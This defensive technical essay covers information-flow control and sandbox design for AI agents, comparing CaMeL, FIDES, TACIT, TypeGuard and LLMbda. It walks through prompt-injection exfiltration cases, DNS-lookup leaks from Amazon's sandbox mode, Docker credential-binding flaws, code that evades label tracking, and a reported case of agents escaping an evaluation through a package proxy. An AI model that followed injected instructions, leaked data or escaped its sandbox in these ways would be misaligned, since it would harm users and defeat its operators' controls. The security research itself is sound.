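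Operating-system researchers met this problem soon after they invented capabilities. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program needs the data to do its job, so access control can't withhold it, but the customer wants to be sure that no copy reaches the program's owner. The program could write to a file the owner can read, or hide the data in the bill for its services. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can measure. Lampson called routes like this last one, which nobody designed for communication, covert channels. In the support agent's case, the model writes the program, and whoever submits a hostile ticket is in the position of the program's owner.

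Odersky and colleagues point out that an agent leaks data by moving it from one permitted call to another, without ever crossing the sandbox's boundary.

Dorothy Denning supplied a rule for such movements in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Each piece of data carries a label, and each destination accepts only certain labels. In a simple version, the label is the set of stores that the data came from:

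```text
label(a combined with b) = label(a) ∪ label(b)
v may go to d only if label(v) ⊆ accepts(d)
```

The labels form a lattice, so any two have a single least restrictive label that covers both. Denning also distinguished explicit flows, in which a program copies data, from implicit ones, in which the data determines what the program does. A program that posts "yes" if a customer owes more than $1,000 and "no" otherwise never copies the balance, but anyone who reads the post learns something about it.

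A sandbox with bindings has no such labels. Without controls inside the sandbox, code can copy any data it can read to anywhere it can write. Scanning the output for card numbers helps little, because the code can encode a number in many ways before writing it.

### Three stores in, two stores out

Suppose the support agent can now read three stores: TICKETS, DOCS (the product manuals) and BILLING (customers' payment records). It can write to two others, REPLIES (answers to customers) and ISSUES (the public bug tracker). Data from each readable store can reach each writable one, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 possible flows.

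The company could split the work between two sandboxes. One reads BILLING and writes REPLIES. The other reads TICKETS and DOCS and writes ISSUES. That leaves three flows and blocks the one the company fears most, from BILLING to ISSUES.

The count wrongly treats all flows as equal. The split also closes the flow from TICKETS to REPLIES, so the sandbox that drafts the answer can't read the complaint. The host would have to give it the customer's number and perhaps a topic from a fixed list, such as "late refund". The flow from TICKETS to ISSUES stays open, so a home address in a ticket could still end up in an issue.

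Labels would fit this case better. If REPLIES accepted data from all three stores and ISSUES accepted data only from TICKETS and DOCS, only the flow from BILLING to ISSUES would be blocked, and the other five would remain. But something would have to track the labels while the agent's code runs.

### The model's conversation joins the sandboxes

The split fails if one model conversation receives the results from both sandboxes. The model runs outside them and reads what each program returns. These two lines come from programs that the same model wrote, one after the other:

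```js
// In the sandbox with BILLING and REPLIES
return await this.env.BILLING.read("82");

// Later, in the sandbox with TICKETS, DOCS and ISSUES
await this.env.ISSUES.create("Refund fails for card ending 4417");
```

The second sandbox has never had a binding to BILLING. The model read the card number in the first sandbox's result and wrote it into the source code of the second sandbox's program. This can happen without an attacker, since a model might include the number to make a bug report more helpful. An attacker can also use the conversation in the other direction, because a hostile ticket that the model reads through the second sandbox can influence the next program it writes for the first.

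| Flow | One sandbox | Two sandboxes, separate conversations | Two sandboxes, one conversation | One sandbox with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICKETS → REPLIES | open | closed | open | open |
| DOCS → REPLIES | open | closed | open | open |
| BILLING → REPLIES | open | open | open | open |
| TICKETS → ISSUES | open | open | open | open |
| DOCS → ISSUES | open | open | open | open |
| BILLING → ISSUES | open | closed | open | closed |
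| Open flows | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Lampson's rule is that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the called program must be confined too. The company can follow this rule by giving each sandbox its own conversation and passing nothing between sandboxes, provided that the agents don't share storage.

Alternatively, the billing program can write its answer directly to REPLIES and return nothing to the model. Code Mode makes this easier, because the model sees only what the program returns. But the model writes the program, including its `return` statement, so the host has to restrict what gets returned, for example by replacing every result with "done" or "failed".

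### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, proposed a popular test for dangerous combinations of agent capabilities. The test is whether an agent has what he called the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the data and send it out, but this attack fails if any one is missing.

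Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule in October 2025. Under its "Agents Rule of Two", until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities in one session: to process untrustworthy input, to access sensitive systems or private data, and to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision, such as human approval.

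Both are quick to apply, and they catch the six-flow version of the support agent at once. In the split version, they also catch a problem that counting flows misses. The sandbox with TICKETS, DOCS and ISSUES has all three parts of the trifecta, though it looks harmless without BILLING. TICKETS supplies two of them, because strangers write the tickets and the tickets contain other customers' private details. ISSUES supplies the third. If the TICKETS binding is limited to one customer, a hostile customer can publish only their own tickets.

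Willison objected to Meta's version, arguing that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things can do harm without any private data. For instance, a hostile ticket could get an agent to close every open bug report. Both tests also assume an attacker, but Jain's agent at Docker posted its private report when no attacker was involved.

The Rule of Two also depends on sessions being separate, and an agent's saved notes can connect them. An agent could read a hostile ticket on Monday, save a note about it, and read the note on Tuesday in a session that has BILLING. Each session has only two of the properties, but the note carries the attacker's text from the first to the second. Human approval is also a weak fallback, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's paid testers caught.

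The most serious objection is that many useful assistants need all three parts of the trifecta. For example, an agent may need to read incoming mail, look up an order and reply. Under the rules, such a task is dangerous, and the only remedy is to involve a person.

### A support thread with a database behind it

In July 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated this kind of leak on a test project at Supabase, a hosted database service built on PostgreSQL. The project had a table of support messages that customers could read and write, and another of secret tokens. A developer's coding agent connected to the database with a key that bypassed its row-level access rules.

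One support message contained instructions for an agent. When the developer asked the agent to look at the open messages, it followed those instructions, read the secret table and wrote the contents into the support thread, where the "attacker" could read them as an ordinary customer. The attack involved no sandbox escape, and the database permissions allowed both the read and the write.

The developer's request needed one readable store and no writable one, so no data had to flow from one store to another (1 × 0 = 0 flows). But the connection let data from every table reach a thread that outsiders could read. A read-only connection, which General Analysis recommended, would have blocked this route. The agent could still have read the secrets into its conversation, and they could then have leaked through any other tool with outside access. A binding limited to the support messages would have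 prevented the agent from reading the secrets at all.

That remedy works because the task didn't need the secrets. When a task needs private data, the controls have to restrict what the program does with that data.

### CaMeL and the plan that comes first

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates deciding what to do from reading untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes how the system divides this work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and trusted information, such as tool descriptions, and writes a Python program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return values. An interpreter runs the program and keeps those values in variables that the planning model never reads.

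For the support agent, the program might be:

```python
# Written before any model reads the ticket
ticket = read_ticket("4711")
bill = read_billing("82")
text = quarantined_model("Summarise the problem", ticket, bill)
create_issue(text)
```

A hostile ticket can change the contents of `text` and, if the program already has branches, influence which one it takes, but it can't add a line to the program.

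The interpreter also attaches labels that record each value's sources and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but they don't refer to resources or give access to them. CaMeL checks the labels against a policy whenever the program calls a tool. In this example, only customer 82 and the support staff may read `bill`, and `text` inherits that limit. A public issue may contain only data that everyone may read, so CaMeL blocks the last line.

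*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines how much of the protection comes from the plan alone in AgentDojo's banking tasks. Of the 144 pairs of task and attack, 97 require an action that a plan for the task would never contain, such as sending money during a request to summarise transactions. In the other 47, the attack could succeed using only actions in the plan, so the labels have to stop it.

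Even the 97 tasks aren't entirely safe. One tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a loop with a case for every tool, so the file's contents decided which tools the program called. This let an attack succeed twice when Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policy checks.

CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete, and Garby and colleagues found gaps. CaMeL does block a program that sends a message directly inside a branch that depends on a secret. But it updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. This short program, based on an example from the 1970s, gets around that:

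```python
a = True
b = True
if balance > limit:
    a = False
if a:
    b = False
# b is now True exactly when balance > limit
```

When the balance is above the limit, the program sets `a` to `False`, and CaMeL labels `a` as secret. The program then skips `b = False`, so CaMeL has no assignment to label, and `b` stays public. When the balance is below the limit, the program never assigns `a` inside the secret branch, so `a` and `b` stay public. In both cases the program can publish `b`, and its value reveals whether the balance is above the limit.

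Data can also leak through CaMeL's retry loop, which runs in ordinary Python outside the interpreter, so CaMeL doesn't track it. The loop lets the model try again after a policy blocks its program. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values according to the branches they depend on. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains why labels that follow only copied data are not enough once a plan branches on untrusted content. A stricter rule must still cover everything the secret influences, including skipped branches and the code around the interpreter.

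CaMeL therefore relies on its interpreter, the policies, the labels that tools attach to their results, and the user's request. Relying on the request becomes a problem when one CaMeL agent delegates to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that the first agent's message could contain an injected instruction, which the second agent would treat as a trusted request.

The extra model calls also cost money. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured token use on the median AgentDojo task at 2.82 times an undefended agent's for input and 2.73 times for output. *CapLite* (2026) tested small models and found that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per episode, compared with 28,000 without a defence. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded in that study.

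### FIDES and the tasks that depend on the data

A fixed plan suits some tasks better than others. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data is. "Send ticket 4711 to the billing team" is data-independent, but "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do.

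Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES for both kinds. FIDES labels every message and tool result for confidentiality and for integrity, meaning whether an attacker could have influenced it. A confidentiality label can be a set of permitted readers. When the agent combines two documents, only people in both sets may read the result. The model's conversation also has a label, which becomes more restrictive as the model reads more restricted or less trustworthy data. Before a consequential tool call, FIDES checks these labels against a policy.

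FIDES would block a leak through the conversation that joined the two sandboxes. After the model reads a billing record, FIDES would label everything the model writes as derived from BILLING and refuse a post to ISSUES. But if every record had this effect, the agent would soon be unable to do much. When reading a result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable that the model can pass to a tool without reading. If the agent needs a detail from it, a quarantined model can extract that detail in a fixed format, such as a yes or no.

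With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. It also completed more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement, by 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with OpenAI's o1. Hiding data in variables therefore recovers some of the work that strict policies would otherwise block. With the policy checks off, hiding and extracting data reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

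FIDES relies on the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the labels at the source. Its guarantee for secrets, called explicit secrecy, covers data that the agent copies but not a secret that determines what the agent does next. Costa and colleagues consider this sufficient against most practical injections. That seems reasonable for an attack that sends out a whole email, but not for one that needs a single fact. A FIDES policy can also let through data that has only a few possible values, because it reveals little. Garby and colleagues point out that an auditor then can't tell a harmless answer from a leak in the same form. FIDES's own evaluation didn't use this option.

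### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL and FIDES track labels while an agent runs. TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, instead uses the compiler for the Scala 3 programming language to reject a leaking program before it runs. In TACIT, "capability" has its usual security meaning again.

Scala records in a function's type which capabilities the function uses. TACIT wraps secret data in a container called `Classified`, whose `map` method applies a function to the contents but accepts only functions that use no capabilities:

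```scala
val bill = readClassified("billing/82.txt")

bill.map(text => text.length)         // accepted, and the result stays wrapped
bill.map(text => issues.create(text)) // rejected, because it uses issues
```

The agent's code can calculate with the record, but it can't write or send anything while it has the contents open. When the program prints a wrapped value, the model receives only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)", while the user's terminal shows the real text. The secret never enters the model's conversation, so the model can't copy it into the next program.

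A support agent still has to understand a billing record to answer a question about it. For this, TACIT passes the record to a second model that has no tools, then wraps that model's answer in a container again. The company has to run and trust this second model. The agent's own model can't base its next action on anything inside the container. It could have the second model draft a reply about an overdue refund, but it couldn't decide to open a refund case because the record shows that a refund is overdue, unless trusted code disclosed that fact.

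TACIT's safety test used a project with a folder of secrets, 120 combinations of ordinary tasks with injected text, and 11 openly malicious requests. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret in 131 trials. Without it, Sonnet leaked in two trials and MiniMax in eleven. The perfect score mainly confirms that the compiler works, since the wrapper makes the tested leak impossible by design.

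The effect on task completion varied. In simulated customer service, agents that wrote Scala solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks than agents that made the usual tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repairs, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's results on AgentDojo as comparable to CaMeL's. With the o4-mini-high model, the two were close in banking, where TACIT completed 59.0% of tasks and CaMeL 62.5%, but not in office work, where TACIT completed 52.9% and CaMeL 81.4%.

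TACIT relies on the compiler, its own library, the software that runs the compiled code, and the second model. The underlying type system has machine-checked proofs, but the restricted version of Scala that agents must use does not yet have them. The compiler cannot check what external commands do, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox for them.

### TypeGuard and agents that write for other agents

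*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) extends type checking from the agent's code to the whole application around it. Its Haskell implementation is called Elba in the paper and TypeGuard in Garby and colleagues' comparison. The developer calls the agent like any other function and specifies the type of result it must produce. That type also determines which effects the agent's program may have. If the developer asks for a whole number, the program can calculate but can't access files or the network.

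TypeGuard uses LIO, an existing Haskell library, to control information flow. LIO keeps a current label for the running program and makes it more restrictive with each read. If the support agent's program read a billing record and then tried to post to ISSUES, LIO would stop it with a runtime error. To avoid restricting the rest of its work, the program can read the record in a separate block and get the result back in sealed form. That block can include another agent. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, this inner agent can use tools, because the label blocks any call that would be unsafe given what the agent has read.

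Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for all correctly typed programs also holds when agents write parts of them. The proof treats the model as an arbitrary source of programs, so it holds even if the model behaves badly, but it still depends on the compiler, LIO and the developer's labels. Because the proof describes a program only by its tool calls, it doesn't cover the timing of those calls.

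Zhou and colleagues compared TypeGuard with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, without attacks. Each cell shows tasks completed without the policies, then with them.

| Model | TypeGuard | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18 → 10 | 15 → 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 → 9 | 16 → 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 → 10 | 17 → 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 14 → 8 | 13 → 4 |

The policies reduced the number of tasks TypeGuard completed by between a third and a half, and reduced CaMeL's by a larger share. With 21 tasks, a difference of one or two means little, but the drop appears in every row. The gap between the systems may partly reflect different policies. TypeGuard also took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it calls the model again after reading data.

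Every model resisted all the standard attacks even without policies, so these attacks can no longer show whether a defence works. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by replacing an inner agent's instructions with any hostile text it received. Depending on the model, 16% to 42% of the attacks then succeeded without policies, while none of 2,940 succeeded with them. The benchmark's scorer flagged 29 of the runs with policies, but a manual review found that opening a fixed web address had triggered the flags and no data had leaked. The simulation is a better test than the standard attacks because it assumes that the attacker already controls the inner agent.

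### Why the checks block honest work

Better software wouldn't recover all the lost tasks. Garby and colleagues quote the TypeGuard researchers' observation that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". For example, an agent told to read a web page and do what it says would have to do what the policy forbids. In Garby and colleagues' own runs, checking everything also cut the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed by about half, to 18 of 48.

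The proposed alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language in which the planning model can deliberately mark an untrusted value as trusted, a step called endorsement. The plan must contain the endorsement before the agent reads any hostile text, and a reviewer can find it in the program. Endorsing a value changes only its integrity label, so secrets remain protected.

LLMbda also has the strongest proof of these systems, which the researchers checked by computer. It establishes a form of noninterference. For secrets, this means that the public results have the same probabilities whatever the secret is:

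```text
P(public result | secret = s) = P(public result | secret = t)   for all s and t
```

The proof covers every program in the language, including those that agents write, but it assumes correct labels at the sources and checks at the destinations. It does not cover what an observer learns from whether a run finishes.

On the banking tasks, an agent built in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks turned off. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Endorsement made both failures possible. Without it, the agent resisted those two attacks as well, but failed legitimate tasks that act on a file's contents. The developer must still choose between security and completing such tasks, but can now make that choice separately for each value.

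### Small answers, timing and the choice of action

Even a well-checked agent often has to reveal something. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and an answer from a list of *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, but these small amounts add up. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and since 2¹⁴ is 16,384, the answers to fourteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. If the host allows five such answers per ticket, one ticket can at best narrow the code down to about 313 possibilities. An attacker who files three tickets gets fifteen answers, so the host has to limit the total number of answers about each secret across all tickets.

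A program's running time can leak the same information even if the program returns no answer. For example, it could finish quickly if a customer is in debt and slowly otherwise. Odersky and colleagues exclude this kind of leak from TACIT's guarantee, and neither Zhou and colleagues' proof nor the noninterference result rules it out. A host can hide the timing by returning every result after the same delay, but then every result takes as long as the slowest one.

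The choice of action is harder to remove because it is often the purpose of the task. If the agent opens a refund case only for customers whose payment failed, anyone who can see the list of cases learns whose payment failed. Hostile text can also influence which action the agent takes. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an error log that the agent may use to identify a broken file but not to decide whether to run an administrator's command. The command's name may come from a trusted list even when the agent chose to run it because of the log.

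Before an agent acts, Santos-Grueiro's system, CXI, checks that there is authority for the action's sensitive fields, for its effect, and for carrying it out at all. In 400 trials with code repositories, it completed 231 tasks safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized action. But CXI doesn't keep data secret. It allows the agent to copy a line from the log into a comment as evidence, without checking who may read the comment.

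Better tracking would not have stopped either of the two successful attacks on LLMbda's agent. In both, the user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL reports a successful attack of the same kind and places it outside its threat model. The support agent would face this problem if a ticket asked for a refund to a new bank account, because a genuine request and a fraudulent one would come from the same store with the same label. The company would have to take the account number from BILLING instead, or confirm the change with the customer.

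## How do sandboxes leak through the connections they allow?

Labels on data are only useful if something checks them at every exit, and several commercial sandboxes have had exits that their customers didn't know about. In 2025 and 2026, researchers, and in one case the agents themselves, got past the limits of such products through connections that the vendor had left open or that somebody had approved, without defeating the isolation software. Each case broke at least one of the four conditions that keep a withheld store out of reach: the code can't break out of the sandbox, every route out is a binding, each binding's code enforces its limit, and the host supplies the right bindings.

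### Name lookups in Amazon's "sandbox" mode

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for building and running AI agents. Its Code Interpreter runs programs that an agent writes, for instance to calculate averages from a spreadsheet a user uploaded. Each session gets its own small virtual machine, built with Firecracker, and the customer picks one of three network modes. Public mode lets the code access the whole internet. VPC mode connects it to a virtual private cloud, a network that the customer sets up and controls. Amazon originally described the third, sandbox mode, as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

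That description was wrong. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), the security company BeyondTrust showed that code in sandbox mode could still look up domain names.

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. A computer normally sends this query to a nearby server, which forwards it to a server run by the name's owner. If an attacker owns the domain, code can leak part of a secret by including it in the name it looks up, without ever opening a connection to the attacker's machine. The reply can carry instructions back to the code.

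BeyondTrust demonstrated the leak with a spreadsheet that contained hostile instructions, which the agent's model followed when it wrote its analysis program. The researchers could then use lookups to run commands inside the virtual machine and read made-up customer records, keys and revenue figures from the account's storage. The route is slow because each lookup carried at most 60 characters of encoded data, or 45 bytes. A one-megabyte file would need more than 22,000 lookups, though a 40-character access key fits into one.

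Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the same gap to Amazon in November 2025. It concluded that the gap probably exists because the virtual machine has to look up S3, Amazon's storage service, by name. In Unit 42's test, the sandbox could look up an Amazon service, as it needed to, but it could also look up an unrelated public site, which it didn't need.

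How much data could leave this way depended on a separate setting, the Code Interpreter's role. A role is Amazon's term for a set of permissions that a program can assume, and the Code Interpreter uses one to access Amazon's other services. The default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit could read every S3 storage area in the customer's account, although an agent that analyses one spreadsheet needs only one file. The role also had full access to the database service DynamoDB and to everything in Amazon's store for passwords and keys.

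Developers could end up with such a broad role even without the default, according to BeyondTrust, because the Code Interpreter can use roles meant for other parts of AgentCore, such as the gateway to an agent's tools, which may legitimately need to fetch passwords. Unit 42 adds that customers trusted the word "sandbox" and attached powerful roles that they would never have given to code in public mode. Code in the virtual machine could also read the role's credentials, so an attacker could send those out as well as the data.

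Two conditions therefore failed. Lookups were a route out of the sandbox that was not a binding, and the default role gave the code far more access than its task required.

### How Amazon replied

Amazon said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". It said that sandbox mode gives network access only to S3, and that S3 needs name lookups. It changed the documentation to describe limited external access and advised customers who want complete isolation to use VPC mode.

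This explains why the sandbox looked up Amazon's own names, but not why it looked up other names. BeyondTrust's timeline also suggests that Amazon did not at first consider the behaviour intended. Amazon reproduced the behaviour three days after receiving the report in September 2025 and released a fix on 1 November. It then withdrew the fix because of "other factors", and in December it decided to change the documentation instead, though it still rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10. On 15 April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings, Amazon closed the route. News reports from March, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, still describe the documentation change as Amazon's final response.

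The advice to use VPC mode left customers to build the isolation that Amazon had promised, including those who had picked sandbox mode because it was simple. Changing the mode doesn't by itself filter DNS lookups. According to Unit 42, the customer can stop this kind of leak by adding a DNS firewall, which controls which names the code may look up. BeyondTrust also lists several network components that the customer has to configure for VPC mode.

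Ram Varadarajan, who heads the security company Acalvio, told Infosecurity Magazine that perimeter controls can't contain agents that run code, so the lesson was not about a bug. The April repair counts against this for lookups, since Amazon did close that gap in the perimeter. His point is stronger for the default role, because a customer who keeps it depends entirely on the perimeter having no other gap.

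Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex in small virtual machines, had the same gap. It checks the agents' web traffic against an allowlist, but its built-in name server forwarded every lookup without consulting that list, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. This is easy to miss because a program looks up a name through a separate service before it opens the connection that the filter inspects. A sandbox meant to have no network access must refuse lookups as well as connections, and an allowlist must cover both.

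### A real key sent to the wrong server

In April 2026 Daytona (2026), a company that provides sandboxes for agents, told customers to replace keys that its default sandboxes had exposed.

Credential injection, which the web version of Claude Code uses for Git, is meant to prevent such leaks. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a version in which the sandbox contains only a placeholder and a proxy on the developer's machine adds the real key. Cloud Native Now's *The Questions Every Team Asks About Docker Sandboxes* concludes that even a fully compromised sandbox contains no secrets to steal. That may be true of the sandbox, but the proxy still has the key and controls where it is sent.

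A flaw with the number CVE-2026-136998 affected that decision. Developers can start a Docker sandbox from a kit, a package that sets up an agent's environment and may come from a third party. The kit lists the keys that the agent needs and the servers that should receive them. On the first run, Docker asks the developer to approve these and saves the answer in a file like this:

```yaml
bindings:
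  anthropic:
    apiKey:
      domains: [api.anthropic.com]
```

Docker calls this record a credential binding, although it only notes what the developer approved and is not a reference that the agent's code can call. Docker promised to ask again whenever a kit requested servers that the record didn't cover. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese report on the flaw, explains that later runs didn't work this way. They checked only whether the developer had approved the service, here Anthropic, and not which server would receive the key. In outline, the faulty check and its repair look like this:

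```js
// From version 0.43.0 until the repair
allowed = service in bindings;

// From version 0.55.0
allowed = service in bindings
  && bindings[service].apiKey.domains.includes(server);
```

If an update to the kit replaced Anthropic's server with an attacker's, the proxy would send the real key to the attacker without anyone's approval. PCQuest reports that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test Anthropic key. The flaw affected 13 services that shared the same code, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google. A thief could run up charges on a stolen AI key or read private source code with a GitHub token that had enough permissions.

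According to Docker's documentation, the kit's own rules and network permissions also restricted which requests could carry the key. That gives some protection against a hijacked agent but none against a malicious update, because whoever controls the kit writes those rules. Like Hardy's compiler, the proxy got its authority from one party, the developer, and the name of the destination from another, the kit.

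The theft was hard to notice because the log recorded that Docker had allowed a connection but not that the proxy had added a key to it. An administrator would have seen an ordinary entry. PCQuest notes that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation, but this is only mildly reassuring because victims couldn't have found the theft in that log. PCQuest advises users to replace any key that may have leaked and to check their bills and repositories for unfamiliar activity.

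Docker repaired the behaviour rather than defending it as intended. Version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026, contains the repair and also treats a record with no approved server as if the record didn't exist. Docker (2026) had made a similar change four weeks earlier for custom secrets, which developers define themselves. Since version 0.51.0, the proxy inserts such a secret only if the developer has named a destination. In June, according to NewReleases' *github docker/sbx-releases v0.33.0-rc3*, Docker already had a setting that dropped keys for unapproved servers when a sandbox started. Docker evidently knew the right rule, but one path through its software didn't apply it. The third condition failed because the proxy, which is the code behind the connection, didn't enforce the limit that the developer had approved.

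A kit can also weaken the protection. Docker states as a general rule that credential values never enter the virtual machine, but a kit can switch off the placeholder for OAuth logins, and the real token then enters the sandbox. Docker documents this option and its consequence, so developers can check each kit for it.

By default, Docker also forwards the developer's SSH agent, a program that signs logins to other machines, although kits in the newest format have to request it. Code in the sandbox can't read the private key but can request signatures with it. How much harm a hijacked AI agent can do then depends on which servers the sandbox is allowed to reach.

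### An approved host with a stranger's account

A sandbox's network rules usually name a host, such as github.com, where millions of people have accounts. If code in the sandbox logs in to an approved host with an attacker's key, it can send data to the attacker's account without contacting any unapproved address. The attacker has to get the key into the sandbox first, but a hostile document can contain a key as easily as instructions.

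Anthropic's file interface could leak data through an allowed connection. An agent that runs on Claude needs Anthropic's address to reach the model, so the allowlist included that address. Customers can also upload files there, and the service stores each upload in the account whose key came with the request. Hostile text containing an attacker's key could therefore lead an agent to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The allowlist permitted the upload because the data went only to Anthropic.

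Many allowlists are wider than this. Docker's *Security model* warns that the default list includes every address ending in googleapis.com, which covers many services besides AI models, including Google's cloud storage, where anybody can open an account. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”*, a Japanese report on Docker's advice to developers, includes the warning that refusing connections by default but allowing a long list of exceptions is closer to allowing them by default than it looks.

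Some products restrict which programs can connect, as well as which hosts they can reach. According to Lasso Security, the default policy in NemoClaw, the Nvidia wrapper, lets Git and GitHub's command-line tool connect to GitHub. The policy blocks other programs, but Git can still send files to any repository for which it has a valid key. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* argues that rules about hosts are often too coarse for this reason. Formal sells products in this field, but the file interface supports its argument.

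Amazon's sandbox mode raises the same question, because S3 holds the data of all Amazon's storage customers. Inside the virtual machine, Unit 42 found a signed web address for uploading logs to Amazon's own storage, not the customer's. The signature covered only one location, and Amazon said its own software used the address for logging. Still, the address suggests that the permitted connection to S3 was not limited to the customer's account. Neither Unit 42 nor BeyondTrust reports trying to reach an unrelated customer's storage, so it is unclear whether data could have left that way.

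Credential injection can fix this weakness if the proxy removes any key the code supplies. Vercel's proxy overwrites any header the sandboxed code has set with the same name as the injected one, so the code can't substitute its own login, according to Host Hunters' *Safely inject credentials in HTTP headers with Vercel Sandbox*. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026) describes the same approach for requests to AI models, where the router replaces the agent's credentials with the owner's.

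A proxy can inject the owner's key by overwriting the login header or by replacing a placeholder. Both methods keep the owner's key secret, but only overwriting also keeps a stranger's key out. Docker's proxy overwrites the header for its built-in services, which has the same effect as Vercel's method. For custom secrets, which Docker still calls experimental, the proxy looks for the placeholder in the request's headers and replaces it with the real key. If hostile code sends a stranger's key instead of the placeholder, the proxy has nothing to replace and, by Docker's description, would send the request unchanged.

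Even a proxy that overwrites one header would miss a key sent elsewhere in the request, because some services also accept keys in another header, in the web address or in the body.

Restricting code to the owner's account may still not be enough. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how the malware used AI coding agents already installed on victims' machines to search for keys and passwords, then put the findings in public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. According to @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*, the security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 secrets from 1,079 repositories. The agents were not in a sandbox, but a rule that limited connections to GitHub and the victim's own account would have let this traffic through.

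A rule also has to fix the place within the account:

| What the rule fixes | Data to a stranger's account | Data to a public place in the owner's account | Data to the intended place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | open | open | open |
| Host and account | closed | open | open |
| Host, account and place | closed | closed | open |

Docker's built-in GitHub service belongs in the second row. The proxy adds the owner's token to requests to several GitHub addresses, including gist.github.com, where users publish short texts. The token's permissions may limit what those requests can do, if the developer chose them carefully.

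### A service with more reach than the sandbox

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They did so through a package proxy that they were allowed to use and that could reach more systems than they could reach directly.

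A package proxy downloads software libraries for machines that have no internet access. Anyone who writes an allowlist will tend to consider it safe, because they ask what data the sandbox could send there, and a service inside the company seems an unlikely place for data to leak. GitLab, which sells tools for software development, recommends also asking what the service itself can reach. In the worst case, the agent takes the service over:

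```text
reach as the allowlist states it = {package proxy}
reach if the agent takes it over = {package proxy} ∪ everything the proxy can reach
```

If one of those further services is also vulnerable, the set includes whatever that service can reach. A list with one entry can therefore give access to the whole internet. Varda's picture-fetching server has the same structure, since a user chooses the address and a server with wider network access makes the request.

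GitLab suggests limiting the proxy's own outbound connections to the libraries' official sources. This is its most dependable recommendation, because the limit holds even after an agent takes control of the proxy, provided that something outside the proxy enforces it. GitLab also recommends blocking the parts of the proxy that aren't needed to download libraries, such as its administrative functions. An agent can then reach fewer flaws, but someone has to identify those parts and keep the list current. Monitoring can also help, since a package proxy's normal traffic is repetitive and unusual requests stand out.

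### Would a narrow binding have prevented these leaks?

In the table below, a filtered network connection counts as a binding, though a very broad one. A dash means nobody reported a failure.

| Case | Code can't break out | Every route is a binding | Binding enforces its limit | Host hands over the right bindings | Would a narrow binding have prevented the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | – | failed | – | failed | No, but much less could have leaked |
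| Docker Sandboxes, name lookups | – | failed | – | – | No |
| Docker Sandboxes, credentials | – | – | failed | – | Yes, unless the kit supplies the binding |
| Approved host, stranger's account | – | – | failed | – | Yes, if it fixes the account and the place |
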